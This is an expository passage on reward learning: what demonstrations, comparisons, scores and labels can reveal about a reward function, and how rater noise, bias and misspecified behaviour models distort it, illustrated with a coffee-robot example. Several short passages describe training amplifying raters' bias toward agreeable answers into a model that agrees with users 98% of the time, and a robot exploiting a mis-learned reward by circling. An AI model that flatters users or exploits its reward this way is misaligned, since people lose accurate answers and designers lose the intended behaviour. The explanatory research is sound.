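Many reward functions usually fit the evidence equally well. More data rules out some of the wrong ones, but no amount of data can rule out those that would lead people to behave exactly as they would under the correct one. A source's identifiability is how fully unlimited data from it would determine the reward function.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what unlimited data could reveal for most of the sources in the previous sections. Let f(R) be all the data from a given source that a person with reward function R would eventually supply. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can tell R₁ and R₂ apart, so they belong to the same group. Skalse and colleagues call the set of groups the source's invariance partition.

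Whether a large group is a problem depends on how the reward function will be used. Let g(R) be what the designer wants from the reward function R, such as the best policy. The source is good enough if all reward functions in the same group have the same g. A coffee robot that has learned returns of 0, 1 and 3 for the spill (A), the slow cup (B) and the fast cup (C) will make the same choices as one that has learned 0, 2 and 6, so confusing these two does no harm. Confusing 0, 1 and 3 with 0, 1 and 1.2 does harm because the best choice changes, even though the ranking of the three outcomes is the same. Dashing, which ends in a spill half the time and a fast cup otherwise, averages 1.5 with the first set of returns and 0.6 with the second, while walking is worth 1 with both.

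The theorems below cover tasks with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1. They also assume people follow the algorithm's behaviour model exactly, so the results describe the most each source could reveal under that model.

### Potential shaping

Most of the sources cannot detect one particular change to the reward. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

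R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward here may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and the action. Each step adds to the reward the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves.

Suppose the coffee robot goes from the kitchen to the hall, then to its owner, with γ = 0.9. The owner's reward function gives 0 for the first step and 3 for the second, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the hall has a potential of 2 and every other place has a potential of 0, the reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 for the first step and 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 for the second. The return is still 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7. The robot can't gain by repeatedly entering the hall, because stepping back into the kitchen subtracts 2, which after discounting cancels the 1.8. If the kitchen had a potential of 1, the return of every trajectory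 that starts there would fall by exactly 1, and the differences between their returns would stay the same.

Ng and two co-authors proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so a designer who only wants a good policy can ignore the shaping.

### What demonstrations leave open

Suppose the owner, like the robot, has to choose between walking and dashing, and always makes the better choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal demonstrations determine the reward function up to any change that keeps the same actions best in every state. In symbols, R₂ fits the demonstrations if some function Ψ satisfies

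average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions the demonstrator takes. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under R₂. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, an owner who always dashes has shown only that C is worth more than 2. It could be 3 or 300. For a robot in the same house that is enough, since all these values tell it to dash.

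The theorem requires the demonstrator to take every optimal action at least some of the time. Otherwise, an undemonstrated action might be just as good as the demonstrated one, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit the demonstrations, as it did for Ng and Russell.

A Boltzmann demonstrator reveals more about the reward, because the frequency of each action depends on how good it is. At a temperature of 1, the owner dashes 62% of the time, which implies that dashing is worth 0.5 more than walking. The temperature has to be known, since doubling both it and all the rewards would produce the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that such demonstrations determine R up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible results without changing their average. The same theorem holds for maximum causal entropy demonstrators.

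In the coffee example, the designer therefore learns that dashing is worth 1.5 on average, but not the separate values of A and C. The owner could value a spill at 0 and a fast cup at 3, or a spill at 3 and a fast cup at 0, and would dash equally often in both cases.

### When the odds change

In the original house, confusing these two owners does no harm. Suppose the owner buys cups with lids, so that dashing ends in a spill only one time in ten. Dashing is then worth 2.7 to an owner who likes fast coffee and 0.3 to one who likes spills, while walking is still worth 1. If the owner likes fast coffee but the robot has learned that the owner likes spills, it will switch from dashing to walking, even though dashing is worth more to this owner.

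Skalse and colleagues show that the error has no limit. Take any true reward R₁, any two sets of odds, and any function L(s, a) at all. Some reward R₂ fits the demonstrations from the first environment perfectly, yet under the second set of odds its average reward is

average of R₂(s, a, s′) = L(s, a)

for every state and action whose odds have changed. Unlimited demonstrations therefore put no constraint on what the learned reward will recommend there. This applies to optimal demonstrations as well as noisy ones. If the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution becomes impossible and the theorem no longer applies. This helps explain why the guarantee for AIRL, the adversarial method in the previous section, came with restrictions on the environment and the reward.

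A person who judges the spilled cup and the fast cup separately avoids this trap, because they judge each outcome without considering its odds. Exact scores for whole trajectories determine the rewards for steps that can occur, up to potential shaping, which is harmless under any odds. The main risk with scores is that the new environment contains steps that could never occur in the old one.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If trajectories in a second environment can differ in ways that trajectories in the first cannot, then some wrong reward passes every test in the first environment but fails in the second. For example, no comparison made in a home without carpets can show how much the owner minds a carpet stain.

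The remedy is to collect evidence in more than one environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that this makes demonstrations less ambiguous when rewards depend only on states and actions. Combining different kinds of evidence can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources can detect changes to the reward that the other misses, using both leaves fewer possible rewards than using either alone. However, in a single environment most sources miss much the same changes.

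### Comparisons, scores and gambles

The table sets out the theorems, with the coffee robot at a temperature of 1. A fragment is any part of a trajectory, including a single step or no steps at all. No source can show the reward for a step that never occurs in its data, so the table leaves such steps out.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that the data cannot show | What the designer learns about the coffee |
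| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best | If A is 0 and B is 1, C is above 2 |
| Boltzmann demonstrations | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Dashing is worth 0.5 more than walking |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state | The returns are 0, 1 and 3 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state | B is 1 above A, and C is 2 above B |
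| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None | The reward for every single step |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least a change of scale, from R to cR with c > 0, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and leaves zeros at zero | C beats B and B beats A |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and a change of scale | C's lead over A is three times B's |

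In the table, noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the rate of mistakes depends on how far apart the two cups are in value. An owner who always picks the better cup picks C over B every time, whether C is worth 3 or 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the owner picks C 88% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second.

This works only if the mistakes have exactly the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Suppose the owner instead presses the wrong button one time in ten, so that the better cup wins 90% of the time for every pair. The data are just as noisy, but they contain no information about the size of the gaps. An algorithm that assumes Bradley–Terry would still infer a gap of 2.2 for every pair.

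The other odd result is that noisy choices between fragments reveal more than exact scores for whole trajectories. In the earlier example, both the original and the shaped rewards gave a return of 2.7, so a perfect score for the whole trip cannot separate them. A choice between stepping into the hall and doing nothing can. The step is worth 0 under the original reward, which makes the choice a coin flip, and 1.8 under the shaped one, which makes people choose the step 86% of the time. In general, if p is the probability of choosing a single step over nothing, its reward is

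R(s, a, s′) = T log(p/(1 − p))

The extra information doesn't change which policy is best, because shaping doesn't either. The theorem also assumes that people judge a step by the reward earned during it. If someone likes the step because the hall is on the way to the living room, they are judging its prospects, and the formula would count those as reward.

Noiseless choices can sometimes reveal the size of a difference in reward if the options are rich enough. An owner who ranks one fast cup above two slow ones shows, ignoring discounting, that C is worth more than twice B. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment in which one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, so doing the first twice equals doing the second once. This tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards but not their scale. In another of their environments, only one step earns anything, and its reward could be any positive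 number.

Gambles give a designer more control. The owner can choose between a certain slow cup and a lottery that yields a fast cup with probability q and a spill otherwise. The owner is indifferent at q = 1/3 if C is worth 3, and at q = 5/6 if C is worth 1.2. The indifference point gives the robot exactly what it needs to decide between walking and dashing, without relying on noise in the owner's choices. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result, which Skalse and colleagues translate into changes to a reward function.

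If the environment doesn't change, most of these sources are enough to find the best policy. The main exception is noiseless comparisons of fragments, which may reveal only how the fragments rank.

### Comparisons against demonstrations

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward function more than unlimited demonstrations do. They assume that the reward is linear, R = w·φ, where φ lists the features and w their weights, and that people never make mistakes. Each piece of evidence then says that one trajectory is at least as good as another:

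w·(Φ(τ⁺) − Φ(τ⁻)) ≥ 0

where Φ(τ) now stands for the discounted feature totals of a trajectory. Every such inequality cuts away half of the possible weights. Larian and colleagues measure the ambiguity as the volume of what is left, with the length of w capped at 1.

A demonstration of the best trajectory implies that it beats every other trajectory from the same starting point. Comparisons can show this too, and they can also rank the inferior trajectories against one another. In the coffee example, with one weight for each outcome, a demonstration of C shows that C beats A and B. By symmetry, a third of the possible weights are consistent with that. The full ranking also puts B above A, which leaves a sixth of the possible weights. The same reasoning applies to corrections and off-switch presses, which are restricted kinds of comparison.

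The proof shows that comparisons never leave more ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. They leave strictly less only if at least one ranking does not already follow from the demonstrations. When people can give only a few answers, demonstrations leave less ambiguity, because one demonstration implies many inequalities at once.

The result is limited because it treats a demonstration as a choice among outcomes that are certain. An owner who dashes despite the risk of a spill has shown that the average value of A and C is above the value of B. The robot needs this fact, which no ranking of A, B and C implies. Larian and colleagues ran their experiments in environments without chance, where the issue does not arise.

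### What success labels leave open

Suppose a labeller counts a trajectory as a success when its return reaches a threshold c, and never makes a mistake. Any change to the reward that moves no trajectory across the threshold then leaves the labels unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, returns of 0, 1 and 3 in the coffee example give the same labels as 0, 1 and 1.2, or even 0, 3 and 1, where the slow cup has the highest return.

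Training on these labels makes the robot walk, because walking always succeeds and dashing succeeds half the time, but the owner wants it to dash. More labels would only reinforce this error. If the owner instead cared only about whether the coffee arrives, the labels would reveal the whole reward function. An algorithm that watched the owner at work would have to rule out other goals to learn that only arrival matters.

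If the labeller's judgements are noisy and the noise follows the logistic curve, success labels become as informative as noisy comparisons of whole trajectories. The probability of a "success" label is σ(R(τ) − c), which is 38% for A, 62% for B and 92% for C. The log-odds are −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and the differences between them recover the reward gaps of 1 and 2. Training labellers until they all agree removes this information.

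### Asking how much better

If gaps matter, the designer can also ask about them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue for doing so with language models. They first prove that no algorithm given only which of two responses is better can always pick the model its developer would prefer.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 responds better to the first prompt, and model 2 responds better to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1 overall, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both developers would answer every comparison the same way, so an algorithm has to give them the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with a model that corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100, and another that improves the style of two answers, worth 0.2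 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

Training does make such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO, which skips the reward model. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the examples the loss ended higher than it began.

The theorem concerns comparisons without noise. If people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and answered each comparison many times, their choice rates would reveal how much better they consider one response than another. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that people follow the model. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally large. There is also usually only one judgement per pair, so choice rates can't be observed.

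Their alternative is to ask for a price. A labeller picks the better response and then states the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. If w is that amount, the reward model minimises

(R̂(better) − R̂(worse) − w)²

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough such data, maximising the learned reward always selects the preferred model, assuming an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeller. They also give a version of DPO, called CDPO, that uses the dollar amounts.

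They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labellers estimated that stating an amount made each comparison take roughly 6 to 10% longer. Many of the amounts are easy to understand. One labeller gave 6.34 for an explanation of common data structures over a response that was a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for the better of two adequate answers about the nuclear family.

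Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the amounts contain more than noise by training one model on them and another on the choices alone, then using both to predict amounts on new examples. The model trained on amounts had 56% lower squared error. Some advantage was expected because it was trained on the quantity being tested, but pure noise would not have produced it. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts are more bunched in the middle than a logistic curve, and treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. The argument is weak because Bradley–Terry describes the noise in repeated choices between the same two responses and does not predict how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

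They then ran three experiments on whether the amounts lead to better models:

- **Small models, real labellers.** Each case involved two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 cases, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, with ties counting as right for both.
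- **Real training, simulated labellers.** An existing reward model played the part of the labeller, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its judgements. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The simulated amounts were exact, so this shows what perfect answers would be worth.
- **Real training, real labellers.** The two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO). When each example counted in proportion to the stated amount, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It was ahead on differences of substance and well behind on differences of style. On Arena-Hard, which counts wins against GPT-4, CDPO won 5.9% of the time and DPO 3.8%.

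The results support the idea that amounts focus training on the errors that matter, but the gains with real data are small. The Arena-Hard result comes from a weak model that rarely won under either method, and scores on knowledge tests hardly changed. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs for the first experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which probably exaggerates its result.

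One limit of the amounts is that the labellers never paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds stated and real payments to be broadly similar, but that research concerns ordinary goods, and few people have experience of buying slightly better text. There were also only five labellers, and only one of them judged each training example. On a small separate set, they agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum put the amounts on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This would only change the scale if there were one labeller, but with five it assumes that they all care equally strongly about the responses they see.

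### Preferences or mistakes?

Everything so far takes the behaviour model as given. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that inferring a person's preferences is much harder without knowing how rational they are. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy, p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and bad habits, and an observer sees only π.

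Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, since p can be a planner that produces π for every reward. An owner who always brings fast coffee may therefore want fast coffee and be good at getting it, may want nothing and act from habit, or may want spills and always be wrong about how to cause them.

Watching the person in more environments would resolve the ambiguity that lidded cups exposed, but not this one. This ambiguity can also do harm, because whatever policy a machine adopts without resolving it, the policy's shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function.

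Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify the right planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any program that generates the right pair can be turned into one that generates an absurd pair by adding a few instructions that run the planner, record the policy, and pair it with a reward function that is always zero. Absurd pairs are therefore always close to the simplest. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes very few instructions, so a person's reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

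Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how far people fall short of their own goals in every situation and why. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The policy alone doesn't contain this information. Critics have focused on this conjecture. The right pair may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, in which case the absurd pairs, which have to be built from the behaviour, would be slightly longer.

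Critics add that the argument would count equally against physics. A physicist explains events by laws and initial conditions, and could always replace them with blank initial conditions and a law that lists every event. Nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless in physics. A defender can answer that the analogy fails because prediction doesn't require a unique split, whether of events into laws and initial conditions or of behavior into goals and mistakes. The split matters only when a machine is supposed to pursue a person's goals without copying the person's mistakes.

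The objection to the conjecture seems fair, but simplicity is still an unreliable guide. Even if the right pair is the simplest, it is at most a few symbols shorter than its mirror image, and a difference that small can depend on the programming language. Ruling out the mirror image takes a further assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot supply them. They do not think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions of this kind, which a designer could try to write down.

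Another option is to learn the planner separately from the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

The theorem also applies to direct labels, since answering a question is behaviour too. A labeller who marks every spill as a success may be confused or dishonest, or may prefer spills. But the designer needs a much simpler assumption about the planner, namely that the labeller understood the question and answered it truthfully. The designer can test this by including a few attempts whose outcome nobody would dispute. Testing a demonstrator in the same way would require a second task where the designer already knows what the person wants, plus the assumption that the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in both tasks.

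## How do noise and bias enter each source?

The theorems in the previous section assume that labellers make no mistakes or that people's choices vary exactly as the behaviour model predicts. Real evidence contains both random and systematic error. Random error varies without a pattern from one judgement to the next, so it averages out as the data grow. Systematic error pushes judgements in the same direction, so more data reduce the reward model's uncertainty without correcting the error.

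### Wrong buttons and hidden spills

Suppose the coffee robot's owner records whether each delivery succeeded, but presses the wrong button 20% of the time. If a way of delivering coffee really succeeds with probability p, the share of "success" labels is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Suppose 20% of success and failure labels are flipped at random. Walking always succeeds, so it is labelled a success 80% of the time. Dashing spills half the time and is labelled a success 50% of the time. The order is still right, and a designer who knows the error rate can recover the true success rates. But the gap between walking and dashing has shrunk from 50 points to 30, so the designer needs about four and a half times as many labels to be equally sure of it.

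Suppose a labeller never presses the wrong button but watches through a camera that hides spills. Every spill would then be labelled a "success", and a robot that spilled every cup would have a perfect record. Using ten labellers per attempt would not help, because they would all see the same picture and agree. Agreement between labellers is therefore a poor check on systematic error, although it can help detect random error.

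Random mistakes can also cause a systematic error if the algorithm is designed for a different kind of noise. In the owner's true rewards, the slow cup is 1 above the spill and the fast cup is 2 above the slow one. If 20% of the owner's comparisons are flipped, a Bradley–Terry algorithm estimates these gaps as 0.57 and 0.99, and more comparisons don't fix this. The order is still correct, but the second gap is now 1.7 times the first instead of twice, because flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones.

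### How much raters disagree

An error rate of 20% is realistic for preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. We would expect this rate if everyone had a fixed preference and each answer had a 20% chance of flipping, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Some people may instead have changed their minds or called the second comparison a tie. When they had first said "much better", they picked the same side 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers kept only the stronger preferences for their reward model.

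Different people disagree at similar rates. Annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. These were hard cases, since the benchmark excluded pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100. Agreement may have risen because the discussion revealed facts that some annotators had missed, or because the more confident annotators persuaded the others.

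Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied how consistently people rate on scales from 0 to 100. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one dataset, a rater gave the same exchange (a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer of help) scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, of harmfulness ratings, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Over three pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

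The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness, so it does not cancel out. The scale may explain part of the difference in scores, since someone who picks numbers at random from 0 to 100 will average 50, which is too low for a very harmful request. The verdicts change whether or not it does. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

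A perfectly consistent rater may still use the scale differently from everyone else. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Asking each of them the same question twice will not reveal the difference.

Raters' standards can also drift, like those of the owner who got used to fast deliveries. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work, such as spending part of the week screening disturbing content, could change what raters reward. The effect averages out if raters have bad days independently and their judgements shift in no particular direction, but not if working conditions push all of them the same way for months. Their hypothesis has no measurements behind it so far, and it is hard to check because preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw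 earlier.

Labelers can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites studies in which people's disagreements on subjective tasks were reproducible and reflected real differences in interpretation. If half of all households want coffee fast and half want it carried carefully, an even split of votes is accurate, but a single reward function can't represent it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human labels for each response and found that reward models' scores matched human ratings much less well where people disagreed, or where they thought two responses were about equally good. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as the format of the text.

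### Long, confident and agreeable answers

Raters of language models also make errors that favour particular kinds of answer. In the best-documented case, they favour answers that agree with the user. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Raters also favour longer answers. A 2026 statistical survey, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that training can produce wordy or exaggerated answers that score well with the reward model but that people judge to be poor. Researchers often include a confident tone among these biases, because it is easy to notice while accuracy takes work to check.

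Training can turn a slight bias in raters' choices into a much stronger bias in the model. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a model starts out giving the two answers equally often, and the penalty for drifting from that starting model is β = 0.1, the optimal-policy formula behind DPO has it give the agreeable answer 98% of the time after training.

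Replacing people with software doesn't remove noise and bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model acting as judge and several existing reward models chose responses that drew on the user's personal information much more often than the users themselves did. Automatic tests can let wrong code pass, and click logs favour whatever is at the top of the page.

### When the behaviour model is wrong

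An inferred reward can be wrong even if the person made no slip, because the algorithm may assume a model of behaviour that doesn't match how people really behave. This mismatch is called misspecification. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a short-sighted person who takes a small reward nearby because a larger one is too many steps away to notice. An algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In their simulations, using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself, which an algorithm can allow for when the bias is known.

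No designer has a perfect model of people, so it matters which errors in the model are tolerable. Skalse and Abate answer this for environments with finitely many states and actions, assuming unlimited data and a correct description of the environment. The table gives their results for the three standard models.

| Assumed model | Errors that still lead to the right best policy | Errors that still lead to the right ranking of all policies |
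| --- | --- | --- |
| People always act optimally | None | None, and outside trivial cases even a correct model does not give the ranking |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as people take the best actions most often in every state and every action sometimes | Only a wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness, which plays the part of the temperature |

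If the coffee owner dashes 90% of the time instead of the 62% the model predicts, a Boltzmann algorithm may get the size of the preference wrong but will still learn that dashing is best. If the owner prefers dashing but walks 60% of the time out of habit, the algorithm will wrongly learn that walking is best.

The standard models are much more sensitive to errors about how people weigh the future. In every environment where actions affect what happens next, even a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward function. This is because potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was built for. Suppose an algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and its inferred reward includes a potential of 200 for the hall. Entering the hall then adds 180 to the reward, and leaving on the next step subtracts 200, which counts for 180 after discounting, so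 the two cancel. If the owner's real discount factor is 0.8, the 200 counts for only 160. Walking in and out of the hall then gains 20 each time, so the inferred reward favors doing that instead of getting the coffee.

The same is true of small errors in the assumed probabilities of each action's results. Both problems are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate cite a large literature finding that people are sensitive to risk and do not discount future rewards at the constant rate the usual models assume.

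Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behaviour model is safe against all small changes in behaviour. The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent to the outcome. An owner who values dashing at 0.01 above walking dashes 50.25% of the time, and one who values it at 0.01 below dashes 49.75% of the time, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. They accept that such people are unlikely, and suggest ruling out very small rewards.

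### Small errors with continuous actions

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a nearly correct model of the demonstrator can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward when actions can take any value in a range, such as a walking speed. For any such environment, assumed model and set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and under every reward function, and whose most likely actions are the demonstrated ones. If the demonstrations came from that demonstrator, the reward parameters inferred with the assumed model would have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

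The proof relies on a quirk in the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the algorithm records the owner walking at a speed of 0.7312 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people who hate fast coffee tend to walk at almost exactly that speed. The range of speeds involved is so narrow that the quirk barely changes their overall behaviour, and a model without it is nearly right. But the one recorded speed falls in that range, which is strong evidence that the owner hates fast coffee. Using a model without the quirk, the algorithm infers from the brisk pace that the owner likes fast coffee.

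Real people are unlikely to have quirks that coincide with the data, and Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result that excludes them:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behaviour model

Here the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The bound requires strong log-concavity, where c is its strength. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as a reward rises, further increases in that reward cannot make it more likely again. The bound also requires that a single reward function fits the data best.

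Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic result. Ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect play incorrectly inferred where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how people really played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. The test was easy, though, because the only unknown was the landing pad's position, a single number.

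Skalse and Abate object that real problems almost never have a unique best-fitting reward, and that two reward functions can be numerically similar but lead to very different behaviour. However, their negative results are worst cases. They show that a harmful reward function can fit the data, but not how often an algorithm would choose it. It seems reasonable to expect a better behaviour model to help in most cases, though this is not guaranteed.

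Demonstrations are also harder to interpret when the demonstrator is still learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero over time. In general, watching them reveals only their preferred action in each state. It need not show how they rank the other actions, because their mistakes may not follow a pattern. If the mistakes fit the Boltzmann model, an algorithm can recover the rewards more fully, with an accuracy that depends on how often the learner visits each state.

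### Judging the decision instead of the reward

The usual model of comparisons, Bradley–Terry, assumes that people judge clips by their returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. Suppose every step costs the coffee robot 1 point until it reaches its owner. In one clip it takes two steps towards the owner, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split of votes, but most people would prefer the clip where the robot moves towards its owner.

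Knox and colleagues capture this with regret, which is how much a clip falls short of the best the robot could have done:

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return available from a state. If the owner is 5 steps away, V(start) is −5. After two steps towards the owner V(end) is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away V(end) is −7, and the regret is 4. If people choose by regret with logistic noise, 98% of them pick the clip with the robot going the right way. In earlier work from 2022, Knox and colleagues found that this model fitted human choices better than the usual one. The two models agree when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, so the comparisons of whole coffee deliveries are unaffected.

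An algorithm that assumes people judge by return will still fit the votes, but it will learn the optimal advantage function instead of the reward. This function gives 0 to the best action in each state and a negative number to any other, based on how much return that action gives up. For the coffee robot, a step towards the owner scores 0 and a step away scores −2, although the true reward for both is −1.

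Mistaking the advantage function for the reward is often harmless. If the advantage function is exact, no policy can earn more than 0, and a policy earns 0 only by taking the best action every time. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. Agents even learn faster, because they get immediate feedback on each action.

An estimated advantage function can be off by a constant. Adding 0.1 to the score of every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so the votes cannot rule out this error. But a robot that earns 0.1 for each step in the right direction, and loses less than that for a step back, can keep increasing its total reward by going in circles. A constant that is too low pushes the robot to finish, even in tasks where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the estimate as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring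 action. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the bias towards or against finishing predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with a known reward of 0, reduces the problem.

An advantage function is also specific to the environment it came from. If someone shuts the door to the hall, pushing forward still scores 0 in a function that depends only on the state and the action, while a detour scores below 0, so the robot would push at the door indefinitely. With the true reward of −1 per step, the robot would look for another way round.

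Knox and colleagues think this mix-up helps explain why training chatbots on comparisons works. Developers typically train on each reply as if the conversation ended there, which makes little sense if the comparisons measure only immediate reward. But if people are already judging how well a reply sets up the rest of the conversation, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct, with no change to the code. Knox and colleagues do not claim that regret describes all human judgements, and they warn against relying on the usual model just because it often works.

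### Differences that raters overlook

Raters may also miss what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as

η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in reward that a careful rater would see, β is how much attention this difference gets, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Here β is unrelated to the drift penalty above. Bradley–Terry is the special case with η = 0 and the same β for every comparison.

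An even split of votes has two possible causes. The options may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. If a stain behind the sofa lowers a delivery's value to the owner by 3 points but gets only 5% of full attention, 54% of raters prefer the clean delivery, the same split as for a fully visible difference of 0.15 points. Bradley–Terry treats both as small differences. Xing argues that this is most dangerous where the flaws are subtle, as in a fluent answer that is slightly misleading.

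Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose three answers to a medical question are worth 2, 1 and 0. The two weaker answers have almost the same wording, so the extra mistake in the worst one is obvious when they are side by side. The best answer has a different layout, which makes its advantages harder to see. Out of 100 votes on each pair, the best answer gets 60 against each of the others, while the middle answer gets 88 against the worst. The best answer totals 120 votes and the middle one totals 128 (88 plus the 40 it got against the best). Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the middle answer first, with a score of about 1.11 to the best answer's 0.98.

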